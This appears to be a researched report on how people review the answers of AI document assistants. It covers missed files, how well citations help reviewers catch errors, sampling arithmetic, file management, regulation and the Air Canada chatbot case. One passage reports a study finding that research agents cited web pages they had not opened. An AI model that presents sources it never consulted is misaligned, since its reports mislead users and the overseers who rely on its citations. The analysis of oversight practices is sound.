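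*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises a distinction from automation research between errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A reviewer can check an assistant's advice against the documents it cites, but the citations do not direct her to files that the assistant missed.

The table applies this to the five failures with order 417, where the correct notice period is 60 days.

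| Failure | What the cited passages show | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| The amendment was not imported | A real clause in the 2022 contract with 30 days | Comparing the folder with the assistant's source list, and checking that scans have readable text |
| Schedule B was not retrieved | The same clause with 30 days | Reading the amendment and looking up its definition of "framework orders" |
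| The assistant used the draft | A real clause with 90 days | Checking the cover and signature page of the cited file |
| The assistant did not resolve the conflict | Three real clauses with three notice periods | Checking which files are signed and which category the order belongs to |
| The order form is missing and the assistant guessed | A real clause with 30 days, but nothing about the order's value | Asking what evidence shows the value, then obtaining the form |

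The unresolved conflict is the easiest to notice because the answer contains three notice periods. A careful reviewer could also notice that no citation supports the assumed value of the order. But a reviewer can't detect the missing amendment from the answer and its citation alone, because both look the same as they would if nobody had changed the contract.

### Do people detect errors when sources are shown?

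In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources help people reject wrong answers. The 308 participants, all adults in the United States, each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers. For each question, they saw an AI answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real web pages, some with both and some with neither.

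| What came with the AI answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources alone helped people both when the AI's answer was right and when it was wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer in either case. Document assistants usually provide both sources and explanations. When people saw both, they rejected wrong answers only slightly more often than when they saw the answer alone. Scores were low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly.

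Some wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but included population figures that put it at about half. Participants were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it was consistent. A conflict between two files can alert reviewers in the same way, but only if the answer includes both values.

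Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened at least one source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Those who opened sources also spent about twice as long on a question. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have clicked more, and opening sources may not explain the whole difference.

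Other studies also found few clicks:

- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. The click rate was highest with ChatGPT, at about 12%.
- According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary.
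- In usage logs from AI tools for scientific research, *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found an average click rate of 5.5% for reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% for those it rated as low quality.

The logs suggest that people do not save their clicks for doubtful answers. These figures all concern web or literature searches, and a lawyer preparing a filing has more reason to check. Even so, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, which looking up the case would normally reveal. When they tested AI models as citation checkers, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but its overall score implies that most of its warnings were false alarms.

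In a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had encountered an invented citation reported checking more often, according to *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026). A missing file is less likely to prompt more checking, because the user may never learn that it was missing.

An assistant may cite a page it has not opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that, depending on the test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 opened between 0.2% and 2.3% of the web pages it cited, and OpenAI's Sol opened between 16% and 30%. Both models cited mostly from search results. A reviewer who opens a cited page may therefore see context that the model never had.

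### Passages, whole documents and AI explanations

Many people skip the sources, but *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people detect errors when they do look. The researchers gave 162 members of the public 15 AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw another AI's explanation of the answer. The researchers excluded articles on which participants had hardly used the material they were given.

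The published averages make it possible to estimate how many wrong answers each group detected. If d is the share detected, then

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3d − 0.3(1 − d).

Correct answers that people accept count equally towards accuracy and acceptance, so they cancel out.

| Material | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers detected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
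| Whole article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 41% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the group with AI explanations was significantly worse at detecting wrong answers. This was a demanding test because the researchers had told the explaining model to justify each answer. An explanation that argued both sides might do less harm, but asking an assistant "Are you sure?" could produce the same kind of one-sided justification.

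The three paragraphs worked well, but participants only had to compare each answer with one article. When answers summarised or listed several facts, participants were most accurate with the whole article, although the difference from the three paragraphs was not statistically significant. Irons and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people working from excerpts were faster but missed more key information.

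### Physicians and convincing citations

Professional knowledge could help people spot weak citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an assistant called CORA, which retrieved passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians had to rate whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own, so they could not skip the sources as most of Kim and colleagues' participants did.

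The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no comparison group without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

Whether the physicians found a citation convincing was closely related to what they did next:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
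|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician wrong | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (77%) | 17 of 50 switched (34%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician right | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (35%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92%) |

Relying on the citations was often sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supportive citation and on 65.8% of the others. But the physicians did not reliably distinguish passages that proved the answer from passages that only discussed the right disease and drug.

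The most worrying figure, 35%, comes from only 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The researchers did not choose which wrong answers had convincing citations, so those questions may have been harder, and the physicians might have changed their minds without any citation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older experiment without citations, in which very experienced radiologists correctly rated 82.3% of mammograms, but only 45.5% when an AI suggestion was wrong.

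Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook from the physicians. This kept the physicians from trusting a passage because of its origin, but as a result the study does not show whether they would have noticed an outdated guideline.

### Better results with court files

The strongest evidence for citations comes from a task with linked documents. A court can issue a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In debt collection cases in Los Angeles, court staff first check about 55 pages, made up of the plaintiff's complaint, the request for judgment and sworn evidence. They must confirm, for example, that the evidence supports the date of the last payment and that the claim is not too old.

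Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for people reviewing these judgments and tested it with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Half of the reviews included AI recommendations with quotations that a program had located in the original files.

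Students who used the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement than unaided students, and took 26% less time. On the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, wrong decisions fell from 14% to 5%. Students with the assistant accepted some incorrect recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of its mistakes.

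One reason for the better result may be that a student can check a quoted payment date in seconds but needs much longer to find it in 55 pages. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations reduce excessive reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with solving the task. A physician who reads a passage about a skin disease, however, still has to work out the diagnosis.

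The students also had a list of the evidence required in each case, so they could see when something was missing, such as a document supporting the payment date. A manager who asks about order 417 has no list of what to look for, which in her case would include an amendment and a definition.

The experiment gives little information about files the assistant failed to retrieve, because such failures were rare during development. It does give some results on gaps and conflicts. Both groups found three of six defects in the evidence of who had owned a debt. When the request for judgment asked for more than the complaint, students with the assistant found 17 of 18 defects and the others found 11. But Worledge and colleagues warn that this apparent improvement depends on only one or two cases that several students reviewed.

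### Four minutes per case

Court attorneys have much less time than the students did. They spend about four minutes on a case and have to check more than a dozen requirements, which leaves at most about 20 seconds for each. The published time savings imply that students needed about 49 seconds per requirement without the assistant and 37 seconds with it. Even at the faster speed, a dozen requirements would take more than seven minutes. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), earlier research found that people are more likely to skip independent checks when under mental strain.

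In their existing reviews, without the assistant, the attorneys missed serious errors. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 cases selected from requests for default judgment. The court had granted all 92, but they found that six had defects that should have led to rejection. An assistant could therefore improve on current practice even if its users overlook some of its mistakes.

### How many errors remain after review

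As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. After review, 4% of all answers are still wrong.

Now suppose that half of the errors are omissions, such as a missed amendment, that citation checks cannot reveal. Among 100 answers, five are wrong in a way that a citation can expose, and reviewers catch three of them. The other five wrong answers pass unnoticed, so seven of the 100 answers remain wrong. In general, the share that remains wrong is

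R = e[1 − c(1 − h)],

where e is the original error rate, h is the share of errors hidden from citation checks, and c is the share of the other errors that reviewers catch.

| Reviewers' checks | Answers still wrong |
|---|---|
| They catch 60% of the visible errors | 7% |
| They catch 80% of the visible errors | 6% |
| They catch every visible error | 5% |
| They catch 60% of the visible errors, but check only a quarter of the answers | 9.25% |
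| They catch 60% of the visible errors, and a separate check for missing files finds half of the hidden ones | 4.5% |

In this example, a separate check that finds only half of the hidden errors achieves more than perfect citation checking would.

The 60% catch rate lies between the 41% and 81% estimates from Irons and colleagues' experiment, in which people had a single article to check. The share of hidden errors is harder to estimate. The Stanford study of legal research tools counted how often missed sources contributed to hallucinations, but excluded answers that were merely incomplete. None of the reliance experiments withheld a needed file from the assistant and measured how many reviewers noticed.

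## Oversight of the files, the tool and the answers

A reviewer who checks citations will not find an amendment that never reached the assistant, so many proposed safeguards apply before anyone asks a question. These include keeping the files in order and testing the tool on questions with known answers. Reviewers then check individual answers. Experiments support some of these practices, but most are only plausible, because there seem to be no published error rates from an office before and after it adopted them.

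### Keeping the files in order

In BetaNews' *Combating misinformation with AI document management*, Stéphan Donzé gives the example of a salesperson who asks a chatbot for a price while a customer waits on the phone. The chatbot takes the price from a list that expired a year ago, and she passes it on. An ordinary search would have shown her several filenames, perhaps one marked "EXPIRED DO NOT USE", and she would have picked the current list. Donzé, who runs the document management software company AODocs, overstates the problem when he claims that chatbots have no way to tell valid documents from obsolete ones. The models that Ouyang and colleagues tested could often tell them apart when they had the dates, but still took some answers from outdated text.

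Companies had to deal with obsolete documents long before they had chatbots. The 2008 edition of ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, required them to prevent the unintended use of such documents and to mark any that they kept. The usual practices for a shared folder differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Practice | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each file | Nobody notices that a file is missing or out of date | Plausible, but untested |
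| One authoritative copy | Colleagues get different answers from different copies | Plausible, but untested |
| Effective and expiry dates | The assistant uses a rule that did not apply on the date in question | With validity dates, Xu's search got 43 of 60 questions about past rules right, compared with 1 without them |
| Removing drafts and superseded versions from the index | The assistant answers from a draft or an old version | In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, replacing a merely distracting passage with an outdated one cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 93.0% to 81.1% |

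In the supply folder from the order 417 example, the owner would add the signed amendment, check that the software had extracted its text, and remove the 90-day draft from the index. Without an owner, each colleague may assume that somebody else has done these tasks. Approval alone is not enough. The articles in the Icelandic archive had been approved, but nobody had updated them for more than a decade.

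When a company removes old versions of a file from the index, it can keep them in a separate archive instead of deleting them, and search that archive only for questions about the past. A lawyer may later need a draft to show what the parties discussed, and an auditor may ask which rule applied in 2023.

The 2022 contract has to stay in the index because it still governs smaller orders. The owner could attach a note to the clause that points to the amendment and Schedule B. Or a lawyer could write a consolidated version that states both notice periods and the threshold, so the assistant could find the rule in a single passage. But the consolidated text is not the document the parties signed, and any mistake in it would affect every later answer that relies on it.

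A team can also cause errors by confusing a document's review date with its expiry date. Suppose a safety policy is due for review in January and nobody reviews it. The policy still applies in February, but a filter that treats the review date as an expiry date would hide it from the assistant.

Donzé recommends starting with small, reliable collections, adding others gradually, and labelling documents to show which are valid. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, scores fell as the archive grew, which supports using small collections. With a small collection, however, the team risks leaving out a folder that contains an amendment.

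### Testing the assistant before people rely on it

A company can build a test set from 50 or 100 real questions from its staff. Someone who knows the files writes down the correct answers and the documents each answer needs. The tester can then measure evidence recall and completeness. The set should include enough questions that need several files, unlike EnterpriseRAG-Bench, where most need only one.

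*Practical briefing* (2026), an AI-assisted guide on a news site, describes a simple test for outdated answers but claims no testing of its own. The tester writes two harmless sample procedures that disagree on one detail, such as whether visitors sign in at reception or at the north gate, and gives the current one a clear version number and effective date. She then asks the assistant a question that depends on that detail, and checks which version it cites and whether she can open that document. The procedures belong in a test folder so that they don't misdirect real visitors.

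Small changes to the two files make it possible to test other failures:

| Change | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Upload the older procedure last | Follow the effective date and ignore the upload date |
| Ask where visitors signed in before the change | Give the old location |
| Add a newer, unsigned draft with a third location | Ignore the draft |
| Remove all dates and version numbers | Report both locations and abstain from choosing |

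One correct answer proves little, because an assistant that picked a version at random would pass half the time. With five separate pairs of procedures, it would pass all five only about 3% of the time (1/2⁵). The benchmarks for versions and conflicting records use planted contradictions in a similar way, so there is good evidence that such tests reveal real failures. It is not known whether a company that runs them ends up with fewer wrong answers.

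The tester also needs questions whose answers are not in the files, such as one about a nonexistent order 471. If the assistant abstains on all 20 such questions in a test, its true failure rate on them could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The tester should also count how often the assistant abstains when the answer is in the files.

Showing users which files were searched could plausibly help them with failures that a citation cannot reveal. The most useful version would list the files in the index, those that failed to import, and those that the search passed to the model. If the signed amendment were a scan without readable text, the purchasing manager could find it among the failed imports. No experiment has measured whether users look at such lists. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source, so many users might ignore a list of files too.

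Results from one test may not hold after a change of model or settings. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, the passage order that suited one model made another less accurate. A company should therefore repeat its tests when the vendor changes the model, when the team adds many files, or when a Claude project switches to retrieval. It should compare the results question by question, because the score could stay at 45 out of 50 even if four right answers became wrong, including one about a notice period, and four wrong answers became right.

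### What 300 correct answers can show

Staff will ask questions that nobody included in the test set, so a company can also check a random sample of the answers they receive. The arithmetic is the same as for the elusion test in litigation. If a share p of all answers is wrong, the probability that a random sample of n answers contains no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A sample without errors would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were 1% or more, and the company can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the checker finds some errors, the upper limit rises:

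| Errors found in 300 answers | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

An error rate of 1% can still mean many mistakes. If staff receive 10,000 answers a month, 100 of them would be wrong.

The limit also depends on the checker recognising every error in the sample. If she recognises only a share s of them and finds none, the upper limit on the true error rate rises to about 1%/s. In the earlier example, citations could expose half of the errors and reviewers caught 60% of those, so s would be 0.3 and the limit about 3.3%. If she cannot recognise a missing amendment, a sample of any size gives no limit for that kind of error.

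The checker should answer each sampled question from the complete set of files before she looks at the assistant's answer. At 15 minutes per question, checking 300 answers would take 75 hours. A company might do this once before a wide release and use smaller samples later. A sample of 59 answers without errors puts the error rate below about 5%.

Rare but important questions need a separate sample. Suppose 2% of all questions concern notice periods, and the assistant answers a fifth of them wrongly. Those errors make up 0.4% of all answers, so a random sample of 300 answers has about a 30% chance of containing none of them. A reviewer who checked 60 answers about notice periods would almost certainly find some.

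### Checking the answers that matter most

Most companies cannot check every answer this thoroughly, so they could grade the review by the cost of a mistake. If an answer is wrong with probability e, a check detects a share d of errors, and a mistake costs L, the check saves e × d × L on average. It pays for itself if

e × d × L > t,

where t is the cost of the check. With an error rate of 5%, a detection rate of 60% and ten minutes of work worth €10, the check is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about €333. An employee who only wants to find the holiday form needs no second check, but a manager about to cancel an €80,000 order does. The calculation is simple, but nobody knows e and d for a typical office.

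The harm from a wrong answer can be hard to judge in advance, because people reuse answers. A wrong arrival date for the crane may do no harm if Ben is only curious, but it may be expensive if a colleague sees it and books a crew for that day. A team could therefore require the full check before somebody acts on an answer, such as by sending a notice, signing a contract or changing a prescription.

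The reviewer should search for later versions of the documents those answers cite. In a contract folder, she can look up the contract number, list every amendment and check which ones are signed. Lawyers already run this kind of search with KeyCite and similar services, and a doctor can compare a note with the current drug orders. The search can reveal superseded documents and missing amendments, but there is no direct test of how many errors it catches.

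When a wrong answer gets through, the company can use a log to find the cause. The log should contain the question, the time, the model's version, the files that the search returned and the final answer. Comparing the returned files with the answer shows whether the search missed Schedule B or the model ignored it. The log can also show which other employees received the same wrong answer. But it will hold confidential questions about clients or patients, so the company has to restrict access to it.

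Somebody then has to correct the file. If Ben changes the crane's date only in an exported briefing, the next colleague will still get the old date from the September PDF. He needs a way to report the error to the file's owner, who can replace the PDF, delete saved notes that repeat the old date and ask the question again. The owner can then add the question to the test set. There are practical reasons to keep logs and give people a way to get files corrected, but no experiment has measured how these measures affect errors.

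### Rules in the United States and the European Union

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 600-1, a profile for generative AI, in July 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Autio, Schwartz and colleagues describe it as a companion to NIST's general AI risk framework, for use across industries. Both are voluntary. The profile's suggested actions include verifying the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during later monitoring. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), NIST expects that generative AI may need additional human review, documentation and management oversight.

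The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties, but its main provisions on human oversight cover only high-risk systems. Article 14 of the 2024 text requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

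Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. That duty might cover a folder of superseded files, but neither article explicitly requires anyone to search for a missing document.

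An assistant that answers questions about supply contracts would normally fall outside these rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. The Act's own list also includes systems that help judges research facts and law, though tools that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks may be exempt. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

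The duties for systems in the listed fields were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is now in force, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products under EU safety legislation, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, a company can follow Articles 14 and 26 voluntarily.

American lawyers have more specific guidance in Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. The opinion interprets the association's model rules of conduct and is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. It covers several duties:

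- Lawyers must understand the abilities and limits of the tools they use, and verify the output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task.
- They must protect client information, and need informed consent before entering it into a tool that learns from its users' input.
- They must check legal citations and other statements before submitting them to a court.
- Managers must set clear policies and train their staff.

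The opinion therefore supports varying the amount of review. In one of its examples, a lawyer uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. She would not necessarily have to read them all if she had already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate.

### Guidance for judges and lawyers in England and Wales

Judges in England and Wales have stricter instructions. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires them to check the accuracy of any information from an AI tool before they use or rely on it. They are personally responsible for everything produced in their name and "must always read the underlying documents". The guidance also applies to clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff.

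The judiciary accepts that AI can be useful for summarising large amounts of text, but advises against using it to find new information that a judge cannot verify independently. It also warns that answers may be incomplete or out of date. A judge who reads the whole court file may notice that an answer omits an amendment, but only if the amendment is in the file.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 9 October 2026, and the October 2025 guidance remains in place alongside it. According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. AI must not decide the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning. A central steering group oversees new tools and pilots,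 and judges can take concerns to it. The pilots already include document summaries, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026).

Solicitors received new guidance in the same month. Legal Cheek's *AI is no substitute for junior lawyers, Law Society warns* (2026) reports that the Law Society, their professional body, requires appropriate human oversight and verification of AI-generated documents and reminds solicitors that they cannot transfer responsibility to an AI system. Their regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, had issued a warning notice on 17 August 2026. Mondaq's *AI And In-house Legal Practice* explains that solicitors who disregard the notice may face disciplinary action. The notice mainly concerns false information in court documents and the exposure of confidential data.

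The Administrative Court, which reviews decisions by public bodies, now expects everyone who brings a case to take reasonable care with AI tools. Lancefield (2026), in *New Judicial Review Guidance Explained*, notes that the duty covers factual matters as well as legal authorities. A breach can lead to cost penalties, dismissal of the claim, contempt proceedings or referral to the police. The duty could cover a lawyer working from a document bundle who told the court that a contract required 30 days' notice without checking for an amendment. But the cases behind the regulator's warning mostly involve invented citations, which are easier to prove.

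### The Air Canada chatbot

Companies can also be responsible for what a chatbot tells their customers. In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

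According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought tickets in both directions and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative also pointed to the linked page. The airline later argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website.

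Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments. He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. The airline had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He concluded that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

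In this case, the link would have exposed the error, unlike the citation to the 2022 contract for order 417. Rivers still decided that Moffatt had acted reasonably by relying on the answer. Under this decision, a company that offers a chatbot to the public cannot count on customers to check the chatbot's answers. Professional users are in a different position, since a solicitor has a duty to verify such answers.

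Air Canada could have found the contradiction with a single test question about refunds after travel. But the case is weak evidence about retrieval errors in current assistants, because the airline provided no information about how its chatbot worked and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Business Law Today also points out that a tribunal, not a court, made the decision. The case was a small claim in British Columbia, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow the ruling.

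### Does full review cancel the time saved?

A common objection to strict oversight is that it removes the main reason for using an assistant. Suppose a lawyer needs 15 minutes to read and summarise each of 40 contracts, or ten hours in total. An assistant produces the summaries in five minutes. If the lawyer then reads every contract to check the summaries, the work still takes about ten hours.

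Checking an answer can be faster than doing the work from the beginning, as it was for the law students in Worledge and colleagues' experiment, but they had a list of the evidence that each case required. Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek reports that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. The purchasing manager does not know the notice period, so a wrong one may look just as acceptable to her as the right one.

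Another reply is to check only a sample, as in the ABA's example. If the lawyer tested eight of the 40 summaries, she would need two hours and save almost eight hours. But eight correct summaries would be weak evidence about the other 32. If 11 of the 40 were wrong, a random sample of eight would still contain no errors about 5.6% of the time, so she could not rule out 11 errors with 95% confidence. Sampling is useful for deciding whether a tool is good enough for routine work, but it cannot show that the summary of the one contract in dispute is correct.

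An assistant may also be valuable for improving work rather than saving time. It might help the court attorneys in Los Angeles notice defects they now miss, even if each review took just as long. Law firms would then gain less financially, because clients pay for the time a task actually takes. Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, reports that firms in England and Wales that charge by time should not bill for the hours a task would have needed without AI. The ABA's opinion allows American lawyers to charge for time spent reviewing the output.

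The objection is strongest for questions that depend on every document. To confirm that none of the 40 contracts has an amendment that changes its liability clause, somebody has to look for amendments to all 40. If the files' owner kept an up-to-date list of signed amendments, that search would be considerably shorter, but maintaining the list would also add to the work of using the assistant.
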